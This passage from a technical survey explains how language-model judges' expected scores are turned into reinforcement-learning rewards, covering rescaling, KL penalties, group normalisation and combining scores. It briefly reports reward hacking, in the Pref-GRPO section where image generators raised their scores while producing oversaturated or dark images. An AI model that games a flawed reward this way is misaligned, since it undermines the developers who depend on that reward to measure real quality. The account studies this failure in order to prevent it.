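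The order of rewards usually matters more than their exact values. Lukasik and colleagues cite a proof that the mean is the best score for ranking when the penalty for putting two items in the wrong order is the difference between their labels. Like the derivation above, the proof requires the true probabilities, which a judge can only approximate.

Their method, regression-aware inference (RAIL), requires no training. It samples several answers and returns the summary, such as their mean, that suits the measure of error. They tested it on three sizes of PaLM 2, which rated how similar two sentences were from 0 to 5, and measured the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. Using the mean of 16 samples instead of greedy decoding lowered the RMSE from 1.078 to 1.028 for the smallest model and from 0.628 to 0.610 for the largest. They found that the benefit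 shrank as models grew, sometimes because the larger models' distributions were narrower.

Using the mean can improve the order of the scores without making them more accurate. *RELISH* (2026), a paper on predicting numbers with language models, reports that RAIL beat ordinary prompting on correlation but not on RMSE, possibly because it shrank the predictions or clipped extreme values. Uniform shrinkage would not harm a reward under group normalisation, but clipping would, because it removes the differences between the best outputs.

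### Fine-tuning with rationales

Lukasik and others then moved the mean into training, in a method called regression-aware fine-tuning (RAFT). It minimises $(s-y^*)^2$, but its judge gives a rating without first writing a rationale. Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, added the rationale. For an input $x$, a rationale $c$ and a label $y^*$ on a scale of 1 to 5, their loss is

$$\lambda\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{5} i\,P(i\mid x,c) - y^*\Bigr)^2 - \log P(c,y^*\mid x).$$

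The first term trains the expected score that the judge gives after the rationale. The second is ordinary cross-entropy on the rationale and the label, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Chiang and colleagues also tried training with cross-entropy first and squared error alone afterwards. The judge could then no longer write coherent rationales and often never reached the phrase that introduces the score.

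The training data contained about 100,000 responses with rationales and scores from GPT-4, but in use the judge has to score a response after writing its own rationale. After a first stage of training, the judge's RMSE on the training examples was 0.12 with GPT-4's rationales and 0.63 with its own. Chiang and colleagues therefore kept this judge's rationales, replaced its scores with the original scores, and trained a fresh copy of the starting model on the result. The final judge's RMSE with its own rationales was 0.45.

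The table gives the Pearson correlation between each Mistral-7B-based judge's scores and the labels, averaged over four test sets. The first-stage judge wrote the rationales marked "self-written".

| Training loss | Rationales in training | Score used | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | None | Printed | 0.488 |
| Squared error (RAFT) | None | Mean | 0.623 |
| Cross-entropy | GPT-4's | Printed | 0.557 |
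| Cross-entropy | Self-written | Printed | 0.521 |
| Cross-entropy | Self-written | Mean | 0.617 |
| Both | GPT-4's | Mean | 0.556 |
| Both (TRACT) | Self-written | Mean | 0.650 |

The three rows with self-written rationales separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the readout. Using the mean instead of the printed rating raised the correlation from 0.521 to 0.617, and adding squared error to the loss raised it to 0.650. About three-quarters of the gain therefore came from changing the readout, which any developer with access to the probabilities can do without changing the loss. RAFT reached 0.623 without rationales, so they added little to it.

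These correlations pool responses to many prompts, which is the usual drawback of using them as evidence about rewards. The training labels came from GPT-4, so a more accurate judge here is one that better reproduces GPT-4's ratings, including any bias in them. Chiang and colleagues did not train a policy on the scores.

### Reinforcement learning on the expected score

TRACT treats every self-written rationale as a good example, even one that would lead to the wrong score. *REAL* instead has the judge write several rationales for each response and reinforces those that lead to accurate scores. The model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, is now the judge itself. The objective to minimise is

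$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Bigl[\bigl(s_\theta(x,c)-y^*\bigr)^2 - \lambda\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,c)\Bigr],$$

where $s_\theta(x,c)$ is the expected score after rationale $c$. The reward for a rationale is the negative of the expression in the brackets.

Unlike a frozen judge's score, this reward depends on the parameters being trained, because the same model writes the rationale and assigns the probabilities. With $\pi_c$ as the probability of rationale $c$ and $r_c$ as its reward, the average reward is $\sum_c \pi_c r_c$, and both factors change with $\theta$. The product rule therefore gives a gradient with two terms:

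$$\nabla_\theta\sum_c \pi_c r_c = \sum_c \pi_c\bigl(r_c\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_c + \nabla_\theta r_c\bigr).$$

The first term is an ordinary policy gradient, which makes a rationale more likely in proportion to its reward. The second holds the rationale fixed and moves the score probabilities directly towards the label, as fine-tuning would. The researchers sample 16 rationales per response and subtract from each reward the mean of the other 15. They then standardise the result, limit it to between −1 and 1, and give the second term a weight of 0.01.

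A reward based on squared error can distinguish between rationales that lead to the same printed rating. Suppose the label is 5 and two rationales lead to a printed "5", but their expected scores are 4.99 and 4.70. A reward for printing the right rating is 1 in both cases, while the squared errors are 0.0001 and 0.09.

The table compares average Pearson correlations on the same four test sets, all calculated from the expected score. The researchers ran only RAFT and REAL on the largest model.

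| Training method | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT | 0.556 | 0.619 | 0.626 |
| TRACT | 0.632 | 0.631 | – |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for the exact rating | 0.641 | 0.632 | – |
| REAL | 0.679 | 0.670 | 0.710 |

REAL's advantage came from the three test sets that differ most from the training data. On the fourth, the official test set for that data, it did slightly worse than TRACT, scoring 0.932 to TRACT's 0.939 with Mistral-7B and 0.920 to 0.949 with Qwen3-8B.

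Whether squared error causes the improvement is less clear. JEPO, an earlier method, rewards the log-probability of the correct rating and ignores the distance between ratings. In the researchers' reimplementation, it reached 0.663 with Mistral-7B. REAL reached 0.660 with squared error alone ($\lambda=0$) and 0.679 with both parts. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the squared error of the printed rating reached 0.634. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from rewarding the judge's probabilities instead of its printed ratings, with a smaller amount from accounting for the distance between ratings. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 could also have other causes, since TRACT scored 0.650 in its own paper and 0.632 in this rerun.

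REAL proves that the score with the lowest expected squared error also has the highest possible Pearson correlation with the labels. So does any positive linear rescaling of that score, so scores can correlate highly with the labels even if they are all too high or too close together. With Mistral-7B, REAL's RMSE was 0.968 on a 5-point scale, down from 1.103 for TRACT. A reward has to reflect smaller differences than that between answers to the same prompt, which is possible only if the judge's errors on those answers are similar enough to cancel.

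Training removed most of the noise that comes from the choice of rationale. After training, averaging the expected score over ten rationales raised the correlation only from 0.679 to 0.681 and lowered the RMSE only to 0.964. If the errors are independent, the expected score varied between rationales with a standard deviation of about 0.1. One rationale per output would therefore be nearly as good as ten and would take much less computation during training.

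Responses from newer models were much harder to judge. On ArenaHard 2.0, a set of difficult user requests, the REAL judge based on Mistral-7B agreed with GPT-4.1 in 81 to 98 of 750 cases, depending on which of three recent models wrote the responses. TRACT agreed in 56 to 85. Agreement this low may partly reflect a strict measure, but it suggests that the judge may be unreliable as a reward for a modern policy. The study did not train such a policy.

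### Fractional labels and whole-number scores

Ji and colleagues used expert ratings that could fall between two whole numbers. The experts rated proposed proof steps for Lean 4, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. They gave each step separate scores from 1.0 to 5.0 for its logic, its fit with the current state of the proof and its clarity. For example, a proposal to use the Pythagorean theorem to show that $n\cdot n>0$ when $n>0$ might deserve a moderate score for logic but a low one for fit.

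Labels of 3.6 and 4.4 both round to 4, so a judge that learns only to print whole numbers can't distinguish the two steps. Expected Value Alignment (EVA) keeps whole numbers in the output but trains the mean over five anchor tokens, "1" to "5", to match the original label. Its joint loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \frac{\alpha}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}(s_k-y_k^*)^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is cross-entropy on the written critique and the rounded scores, $s_k$ is the expected score on dimension $k$, $y_k^*$ is its unrounded label, and $\alpha$ is 0.5.

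The two parts of the loss partly conflict. For a label of 3.6, cross-entropy falls as the probability on "4" rises. A judge can produce the right mean with 0.6 on "4" and 0.4 on "3", or with about 0.87 on "4" and 0.13 on "1", and the second option has the lower cross-entropy. Training that starts from a sensible model may never reach the second option, but the loss doesn't rule it out. The spread of an EVA judge's distribution may therefore not measure its uncertainty, which matters for risk-averse rewards.

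Ji and colleagues trained a judge from Qwen2.5-1.5B on about 1,800 records and tested it on another 400. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge scored a correct proposal above a flawed one for the same proof state. The value head is an extra layer that outputs a number directly, without a critique.

| Judge | Squared error, logic | Squared error, fit | Pearson correlation | Ranking accuracy |
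|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, untrained for the task | 0.842 | 1.154 | 0.612 | 72.4% |
| Fine-tuned, printed scores | 0.485 | 0.521 | 0.725 | 78.5% |
| Value head | 0.312 | 0.345 | 0.782 | 81.2% |
| EVA | 0.334 | 0.368 | 0.824 | 84.6% |

EVA ranked proposals best, but the value head had lower squared error. This can happen if some of EVA's error is a shift or stretch of the whole scale, which raises squared error without changing the order. Ji and colleagues consider squared error important when reinforcement learning uses the score's numerical value. Under group normalisation, however, ranking accuracy within a proof state is more relevant.

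The lead over the value head is uncertain. The gap is 3.4 points, and each accuracy would have a standard error of about two points even if the test included 400 independent pairs. The lead over printed scores is larger, but that comparison changes both the loss and the readout. Reading the mean from the judge trained only on text would have separated the two effects, and the TRACT results suggest that the change in readout alone could account for much of the gain.

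Sampled critiques sometimes shifted the scores, so Ji and colleagues generated each critique with greedy decoding. This makes the scores reproducible, but each score then depends on a single rationale. They did not use the judge to train a policy or guide a proof search, and they leave reinforcement learning to future work.

### Learning to rate from pairwise labels

All of these methods need a numerical label for each response, which is harder to collect at scale than a preference between two responses. Pairwise labels can still train a pointwise judge, because the judge should give the preferred response a higher rating. J1, a 2025 method by Whitehouse and others, had already used reinforcement learning to train judges that reason before giving a verdict. According to *REAL*, J1 turned existing datasets into judging tasks with checkable answers. It covered several tasks at once, with rating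 single responses as an auxiliary objective.

*IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) makes pointwise rating the main task. For each labelled pair, the judge reads the two responses separately and writes four critiques of each, ending every critique with a printed score from 0 to 10. A critique of the preferred response gets a reward of +1 if its score is above the rejected response's average score, and a critique of the rejected response gets +1 if its score is below the preferred response's average. Otherwise, the reward is −1.

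Suppose four critiques score the preferred response 7, 8, 6 and 8, for an average of 7.25, and four score the rejected response 5, 7, 6 and 8, for an average of 6.5. Among the preferred response's critiques, only the one that gave a 6 gets a reward of −1, because 6 is below the rejected response's average. Among the rejected response's critiques, only the one that gave an 8 gets −1, because 8 is above the preferred response's average. Normalising the rewards within each group of four gives the failed critique an advantage of −1.73 and the other three +0.58 each. Where annotators strongly preferred one response, a score must be above or below the other response's average, as required, by an extra point.

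Song and colleagues also tried a reward closer to the standard reward-model loss. It averages $\sigma(s_c-s_r)$ over all pairings of a preferred score $s_c$ with a rejected score $s_r$, and training with it collapsed. This reward keeps rising as the gap between the two scores widens, even after they are in the right order. The researchers believe that group normalisation amplified this effect until the scores went to the extremes. The simpler reward stops rising once a score is on the correct side of the threshold.

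The labels only rank responses within each prompt, so training on them can't teach the judge to give a 7 the same meaning for every prompt. Only the written rubric encourages this consistency, though training with group normalisation doesn't require it.

Training the main judge, based on Qwen3-32B, on about 21,000 pairs raised its average accuracy on four benchmarks from 73.8% to 77.2%. Averaging eight sampled scores per response raised it further to 81.4%, close to the 81.8% that Song and colleagues list for a J1 judge of the same size that compares responses directly. Averaging also reduced the share of tied pairs from 8.2% to 0.47%. Breaking those ties correctly would explain at most 3.9 points of the 4.2-point gain in accuracy, so averaging must also have corrected some pairs that single noisy scores had put in the wrong order.

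These benchmarks test how well a judge ranks responses to the same prompt, so they measure what a reward has to do more closely than a correlation over many prompts does. Song and colleagues also trained policies with the 32B judge as the reward. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 47.9% to 54.0% on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of difficult multiple-choice questions. It did better than policies trained with a conventional reward model or with RRM, a judge that compares responses in pairs. Qwen2.5-14B improved from 53.3% to 65.0% on MMLU-Pro and from 31.3% to 44.9% on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. Both tests are scored against known answers, so a policy could not improve its results merely by appealing to the judge.

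Averaging four sampled scores for each reward, instead of using one, raised the 7B policy's accuracy from 54.0% to 56.6%. An average of four samples is a better estimate of the expected score than a single sample, so this is direct but limited evidence that a better estimate trains a better policy. Repeated training runs would make the evidence stronger. The experiments also didn't include a policy trained on ratings from the original Qwen3-32B, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from training the judge.

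## Rescaling the score into a reward

An expected score between 1 and 10 can serve as a reward as it stands, but developers usually shift and shrink it first. Lee and colleagues normalise theirs to the range from −1 to 1 without giving a formula. The linear map that does this subtracts the midpoint of the scale, 5.5, and divides by half its width, 4.5:

$$r = \frac{s-5.5}{4.5} = \frac{2s-11}{9}.$$

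Responses A and B, with expected scores of 7.60 and 7.25, get rewards of 0.467 and 0.389, so the gap shrinks from 0.35 to 0.078. *Uniworld-V2* (2025), a paper on training image editors, maps its expected scores to the range from 0 to 1. Applied to scores from 1 to 10, that mapping would give A and B rewards of 0.733 and 0.694, a gap of 0.039. All of these versions keep the order and relative spacing of the scores. Whether the choice matters depends on the training algorithm.

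### Reward scale and the KL penalty

The choice matters when a KL penalty holds the policy near its starting point. For one prompt, the quantity to maximise is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\Bigl[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Bigr].$$

To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta\log\bigl(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\bigr) + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

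$$\beta\log Z - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. Training towards it multiplies the odds of A against B by $e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is 33 for the raw scores, 2.2 for the scores mapped to −1 to 1, and 1.5 for the scores mapped to 0 to 1. Multiplying the scores by 2/9 has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by 4.5, so a developer who copies a value of $\beta$ from another project also needs to know how that project scaled its rewards.

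Adding a constant to every reward does not change the optimal policy, because it multiplies $Z$ and every numerator by the same factor. The constant can differ between prompts, since each prompt has its own $Z$. For example, a developer could subtract a reference answer's score from the score of every output to the same prompt. This baseline can still make training smoother when the algorithm samples only one output per prompt, because it distinguishes a 6 on a hard prompt from a 6 on an easy one, which a value function would otherwise have to learn to do.

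### What group normalisation cancels and what it enlarges

With rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$ for $G$ outputs to one prompt, group normalisation computes

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac1G\sum_j r_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac1G\sum_j (r_j-\mu)^2},$$

as *FairJudge* (2026), a paper on training judges, writes it. The map to −1 to 1 cancels here, as does any other change from $r_i$ to $ar_i+b$ with a positive $a$, because the mean becomes $a\mu+b$ and the standard deviation $a\sigma$.

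The division also removes differences between groups that a developer may want to keep. The standard deviation is 0.11 for four outputs rated 7.1, 7.2, 7.3 and 7.4, and 2.24 for four rated 3, 5, 7 and 9, but both groups get advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. (Code that divides by $G-1$ inside the square root gives ±1.16 and ±0.39 for both groups.) With two outputs per prompt, the advantages are −1 and 1 whether the ratings differ by five points or a thousandth of a point.

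Normalisation also changes how strongly the KL penalty acts. The penalty usually stands outside the normalised advantage, so dividing a group's rewards by $\sigma$ shifts the balance between reward and penalty roughly as much as multiplying $\beta$ by $\sigma$ would. In rating points, the penalty for the group rated 7.1 to 7.4 is one-twentieth as strong as for the group rated 3 to 9.

This would be reasonable if a gap of 0.1 were as trustworthy as a gap of 2. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models each reward as true quality plus noise with variance $\tau^2$. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 rating points, it accounts for about 80% of the variance in the narrow group (0.01 out of 0.0125) but only 0.2% in the wide one (0.01 out of 5). After normalisation both groups have the same influence on the policy, although the narrow group's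 advantages are mostly noise. In that paper's experiments, removing the division improved training when rewards were dense and noisy, and made little difference when they were sparse and noise-free.

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call the enlarged differences an "illusory advantage". When they trained image generators on scores that a reward model gave to one image at a time, the scores kept rising while the images became oversaturated or unnaturally dark. They replaced the scores with win rates from pairwise comparisons. They also point out that shrinking the advantages only slows the drift, because the policy still gains from any feature that the reward model overrates.

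A developer can estimate the noise in a judge's scores by having it score the same response several times. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) compares the spread of these scores with the spread of true rewards within a group, and predicts problems for GRPO when the noise is relatively large. Repeating the same prompt won't reveal much about the noise in an expected score given without a rationale, because the probabilities are essentially the same each time. Rewording the prompt would be a better test.

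### Training without the division

The simplest remedy is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), which trains models to argue about moral questions, subtracts the mean reward of the other outputs in the group and does not divide, because dividing favours prompts whose rewards vary little. Another option is to divide by the standard deviation over a whole batch of prompts, which sets the overall scale but preserves the differences between groups. The table gives the advantage of the highest-rated output in each of the two example groups, which together make up the batch.

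| Method | Group rated 7.1 to 7.4 | Group rated 3 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Group normalisation | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| Subtract the mean of the others | 0.20 | 4.00 |
| The same, after mapping scores to −1 to 1 | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| Subtract the group mean, divide by the batch's standard deviation | 0.09 | 1.90 |

Without any division, the scale of the reward again affects the size of each update and the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation removes most of this effect, but the advantages for one prompt then depend on which other prompts are in the batch.

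The division can also change what the policy learns to do. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains agents to forecast events and rewards the accuracy of their stated probabilities. It shows that dividing by the group's standard deviation changes how much weight each possible outcome gets, and so which forecast training favours. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, the sampled forecasts cluster around 0.7, and the reward is minus the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event happens, the forecasts miss by about 0.3 and the reward pushes them up. If it doesn't, they miss by about 0.7 and the reward pushes them down more than twice as hard. Without the division, these pushes balance on average at 0.7. But the rewards are also more than twice as spread out when the event doesn't happen, so the division makes the two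 pushes equal in size. Because the upward push occurs 70% of the time, the forecasts drift towards 1.

The evidence on dividing is mixed. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trains models to recommend items and studies a reward equal to the share of people who had named the recommended item. If one list in a group matches an item that 1 of 40 people named and the other lists match nothing, normalisation gives that list the same advantage as if all 40 had named it. One run with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model diverged, with its KL divergence rising from 0.6 to 47. A run with a smaller Qwen model and a length control trained normally, and dividing helped in that run. The paper therefore treats the amplified single vote as a worst case.

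### When every rating ties

A group in which every rating ties contributes nothing to the update, with or without the division. A judge's score that forms only part of the reward has a different effect when it ties. In *Correct Is Not Enough*, a planner writes reasoning that a frozen model, the executor, uses to produce a program or an answer. Let $q_i$ be the executor's success rate with plan $i$, $q_0$ its success rate with no plan, and $m_i$ the quality score of the plan. The expected reward is

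$$\tfrac12 q_i + \tfrac12 m_i\,(q_i-q_0).$$

If the judge gives every plan the same score $c$, this becomes

$$\tfrac12(1+c)\,q_i - \tfrac12 c\,q_0.$$

The last term is the same for every plan and $\tfrac12(1+c)$ is positive, so the reward is an increasing linear function of $q_i$. After group normalisation, the advantages are the same as those computed from the success rates alone.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct came close to this case in practice when, as a judge using a rubric that allowed decimals, it gave the top score to 573 of 600 sampled plans. Training with its scores produced a success rate of 51.5% on code benchmarks, compared with 52.3% for training on execution results alone and 54.9% for training with a quality model that had been trained to tell good plans from flawed ones.

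Those were printed scores. Expected scores would probably have separated most of the 573 plans, because two texts rarely get exactly the same probability of a top rating. Group normalisation would then have scaled the tiny gaps up to the size of ordinary ones, which helps only if the gaps reflect quality.

There is some evidence that differences between expected scores reflect differences in quality. In tests by Wang, Zhang and Choi, the better response had the higher mean rating in about 70% of the pairs that tied on the most likely rating. In *Uniworld-V2*, expected scores from 0 to 5 agreed with people on 74.7% of pairs of edited images, compared with 60.8% for printed scores. But both results come from fixed collections, and a policy's outputs for one prompt may be much closer in quality. Xie and colleagues' larger probe gave nearly equal scores within a group, and training with it produced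 a worse policy than training with their smaller probe.

*Uniworld-V2* discards groups whose scores have a high mean and a low variance. For example, when every image in a group follows an instruction to turn a car red, the remaining differences in score mean little. The filter raised the trained editor's benchmark score only from 7.74 to 7.76, which is weak evidence that such groups do much harm. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) finds a larger effect with a different dense reward. It keeps about the 10% of prompts where the model's attempts differ most, plus some hard cases, and reports that training on the unfiltered data made the model collapse.

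In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a finer scale improves training. They had judges assess each rubric criterion with either a true-or-false verdict or a printed rating from 0 to 10, then used GRPO to train two small Qwen models on the results, with eight responses per prompt. Ratings produced fewer tied pairs than verdicts in all eight settings and fewer groups with identical rewards in seven. The policies trained on ratings scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons.

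The results behind that total differed greatly between judges. Ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, but in only three of eight with the much weaker Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. GPT-OSS-20B's ratings usually produced better policies than its true-or-false verdicts, even though the ratings were less accurate in all four settings where the researchers measured accuracy. Many of the differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs, but the results suggest that breaking ties can be worth some loss of accuracy if the judge is good enough.

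### Logarithms, thresholds and ranks

A non-linear map changes the relative spacing of the scores, so group normalisation doesn't cancel it. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) compared several such maps in a pilot experiment that trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the judge. The judge gave the probability that it had written an answer itself, rather than a rating of the answer's quality, and the policy learned to produce answers that the judge would attribute to itself. Each version of the reward used the same judge, question and training settings.

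The table shows each map applied to a group of four outputs with probabilities of 0.02, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.90. The last column gives the pilot's average gain in accuracy, in percentage points, on school mathematics and programming problems. The pilot did not test ranks.

| Reward | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 | Gain in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the probability | −1.61 | −0.05 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 13.3 |
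| Log-odds | −1.43 | −0.32 | 0.48 | 1.27 | 9.3 |
| Probability | −1.20 | −0.67 | 0.50 | 1.37 | 9.0 |
| 1 if above 0.5, otherwise 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 7.3 |
| Rank within the group | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 | – |

Of these tests, the comparison between the probability and the hard verdict most directly measures whether a soft score trains a better policy. Training on the probability gained 1.7 points more on average, but each average has a standard error of about 2 points. The probability did better on mathematics, gaining 17.7 points against 11.7 for the verdict, but worse on programming, gaining 0.3 against 3.0. The pilot had only one training run per reward, so it can't settle the question. It also didn't test ratings from 1 to 10. An equivalent experiment for those would train one policy on a judge's printed ratings and another on the same judge's expected scores.

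The logarithm did best on both tasks, plausibly because it spreads out low probabilities: moving from 0.01 to 0.10 raises the reward as much as moving from 0.10 to 1. On mathematics, the judge's probabilities in the main training runs averaged 37 percentage points below the share of correct answers, so many of the useful differences may have been among low probabilities. If nearly all of a judge's probabilities were close to 1, the logarithm would give almost the same advantages as the probability itself, because it is nearly a straight line there.

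Thresholds suit a judge whose finer distinctions are mostly noise, but normalisation can then give one verdict a great deal of weight. If $m$ of $K$ outputs pass, each passing output gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(K-m)/m}$, which is 1 when half of the outputs pass but 2.65 when only one of eight does. If the judge passed that one output by mistake, training strongly reinforces an output that should have failed. *Cord* (2026), a paper on diffusion language models, derives that the advantage of a single passing output grows with the square root of the group size, and omits the division by the standard deviation. It also omits the division because an output's own reward affects the standard deviation, so the divided advantages may no longer give an unbiased estimate of the gradient.

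Ranks limit the effect of a single extreme score on training, but they discard the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose four outputs are rated 7.1, 7.2, 7.3 and 9.0. Normalising the ratings gives advantages of −0.70, −0.57, −0.45 and 1.72, which treats the first three outputs as nearly equal. Normalising the ranks gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so the output rated 7.3 now has a positive advantage and training makes it more likely. Every group of four without ties gets these same advantages, however small the differences between its ratings.

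Ranks and win rates within a group also add up to the same total for any policy. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) observes that training can't raise the average win rate, yet GRPO still computes updates from win rates. Developers therefore can't use a rising reward curve as a sign of progress and need an outside measure. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) used tournaments between the outputs in a group to train models to write long reports, and a judge not used in training scored the results above those of every baseline. A tournament changes what the judge compares as well as how the scores become rewards, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of using ranks.

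### Adding several scores

When the reward is a sum of scores, their scales matter even under group normalisation. Suppose a judge rates four outputs 5, 6, 7 and 8 for helpfulness and gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 of being safe, so the more helpful outputs are judged less likely to be safe.

| How the developer combines the scores | Totals | Output with the highest reward |
|---|---|---|
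| Add them as they stand | 5.9, 6.7, 7.5, 8.3 | The most helpful |
| Map both to −1 to 1, then add | 0.69, 0.51, 0.33, 0.16 | The safest |
| Normalise each within the group, then add | 0, 0, 0, 0 | None |

In the first two cases, normalising the totals leaves the order of the outputs entirely determined by the score with the larger spread within the group. Putting both scores on the same range doesn't prevent this, because their spreads can still differ. Normalising each score separately gives them equal influence, and the developer can then favour one by giving it a larger weight. *JudgePanel* (2026), which trains a judge on several rewards, uses this approach under the name GDPO. It normalises each reward within the group, adds the results with fixed weights and normalises the totals again over the batch.

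Giving scores equal influence has a drawback when one of them barely varies. If the four safety probabilities were 0.993, 0.992, 0.991 and 0.990, they could still cancel the helpfulness ratings completely after separate normalisation. *Consistency Is Not Validity* has a milder version of this problem. It standardises output length within each group, then subtracts a fixed multiple of the standardised length from a quality score left on its original scale. The penalty therefore has the same spread in every group, and when the outputs are about equally good, length determines which one training favours.

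Multiplying scores is an alternative when one should count only if another is favourable. *Correct Is Not Enough* multiplies the quality score by the improvement in the executor's success rate, so a well-written plan that doesn't help the executor gets no reward for its quality. Adding the quality score instead lowered the success rate on code from 54.9% to 51.6%, slightly below the 52.3% from using execution results alone.

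## Using ratings directly as the reward during training

Direct-RLAIF runs the judge inside the training loop, where it rates each output as soon as the policy writes it. Lee and colleagues tested the method with Google's PaLM 2 XS ("extra-small") as both the judge and the starting point for the policy.

### One training step

Take a policy that is learning to summarise Reddit posts. In their setup, one training step has four parts.

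1. The policy writes a batch of 128 summaries. It samples at a temperature of 0.9, so it sometimes tries wordings other than the most likely one.
2. The judge reads each summary with its post. The training program computes the expected score from the judge's probabilities and maps it to the range from −1 to 1.
3. The program works out the advantage from the reward, the KL penalty and the value function's prediction.
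4. The program changes the policy's weights to make the tokens of each summary more or less likely, and trains the value function to predict the reward better.

Suppose a summary has an expected score of 7.60, which gives a reward of 0.467. Lee and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05, which weights the reward by 0.95 and the penalty by 0.05. If the policy is about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to write this summary, the log-ratio is 2. One common way to apply the penalty is to subtract it from the reward, which gives 0.95 × 0.467 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.343. The reward arrives only at the end of the summary, but it counts equally for every token. At a token where the value function predicted 0.20, the advantage is 0.343 − 0.20 = +0.143, so the token becomes more likely.

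The algorithm needs only a number from the judge, so the judge can run on separate machines.

This update also shows what a policy gains from the expected score. Suppose the judge instead prints a rating $X$ sampled from its rating distribution. The policy gradient is linear in the reward, so

$$\mathbb{E}_X\bigl[(X-V)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\bigr] = (s-V)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta.$$

On average, the sampled rating produces the same update as the expected score $s$, but with more noise. For response A, whose expected score is 7.60, the sampled rating has a variance of 0.74. If the expected scores of the policy's outputs vary around the value function's predictions with a variance of 1, sampling raises the total to 1.74, and training needs roughly 1.7 times as many outputs for an equally precise update. If that variance shrinks to 0.1 as the outputs become more alike, training needs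 about 8.4 times as many. The expected score should therefore help most late in training. The average updates are only approximately equal under group normalisation, and the equality doesn't hold for greedily decoded ratings, because greedy decoding returns the most likely rating rather than the mean.

### Staleness and distillation

One reason to score outputs directly is that a reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's outputs move away from those it was trained on. In the main canonical runs of Lee and colleagues, for example, the average summary grew from 132 characters to 164. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes this as an extrapolation problem.

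Reward models are still in use. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for turning a pretrained language model into an assistant, trains against a ready-made reward model with 8 billion parameters, whose scores it describes as noisy. Of the datasets considered for this stage, HelpSteer3 showed the widest average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses, but this clear separation did not carry over to training. HelpSteer3's prompts are broad and complex, and the reward model could not score the policy's own answers to them consistently.

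An off-the-shelf judge can also become less useful as the policy improves, even though it has no such training set for the policy to outgrow. This can happen if its ratings bunch at the top of the scale, as the prompted judge's did in *Correct Is Not Enough*. One response is to change the criteria during training. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes EvoRubrics, which trains a rubric writer alongside the policy so that the criteria stay useful.

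Lee and colleagues' other reason is that a reward model is a distilled copy of the judge. It learns from verdicts on a limited set of pairs and has to predict the judge's verdicts on everything else. Their figures suggest that this sometimes reduces accuracy. Labels from PaLM 2 L, a much larger model, agreed with human preferences on 78.0% of summary pairs, and a reward model trained on such labels agreed on 74.2%. With PaLM 2 XS as the labeller, however, the labels agreed on 62.7% and the reward model on 66.4%. These figures are only loosely comparable because the test sets differed, and the one for the labels contained only pairs on which annotators were confident. Still, distillation can remove errors as well as information, because a reward model fitted to many noisy labels can average out some of the noise.

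### The cost of judging every output

The Reddit dataset has about 123,000 posts. With 5% of them held out and eight epochs of training, using ratings directly as the reward meant rating roughly 935,000 summaries. Canonical RLAIF needed about 184,000 verdicts, because each of about 92,000 pairs was shown in both orders.

These totals overstate how much more computation the direct method needed, because in canonical RLAIF the reward model also has to score every summary that the policy writes. A judge that gives an expected score without a rationale reads the text once and writes nothing, much as a reward model does. With PaLM 2 XS in both roles, direct-RLAIF therefore needs little more computation per summary and avoids the labelling. A larger judge would need more computation for each summary. Lee and colleagues chose PaLM 2 XS for direct-RLAIF to reduce computing costs, although PaLM 2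 L labelled the pairs in their main canonical runs.

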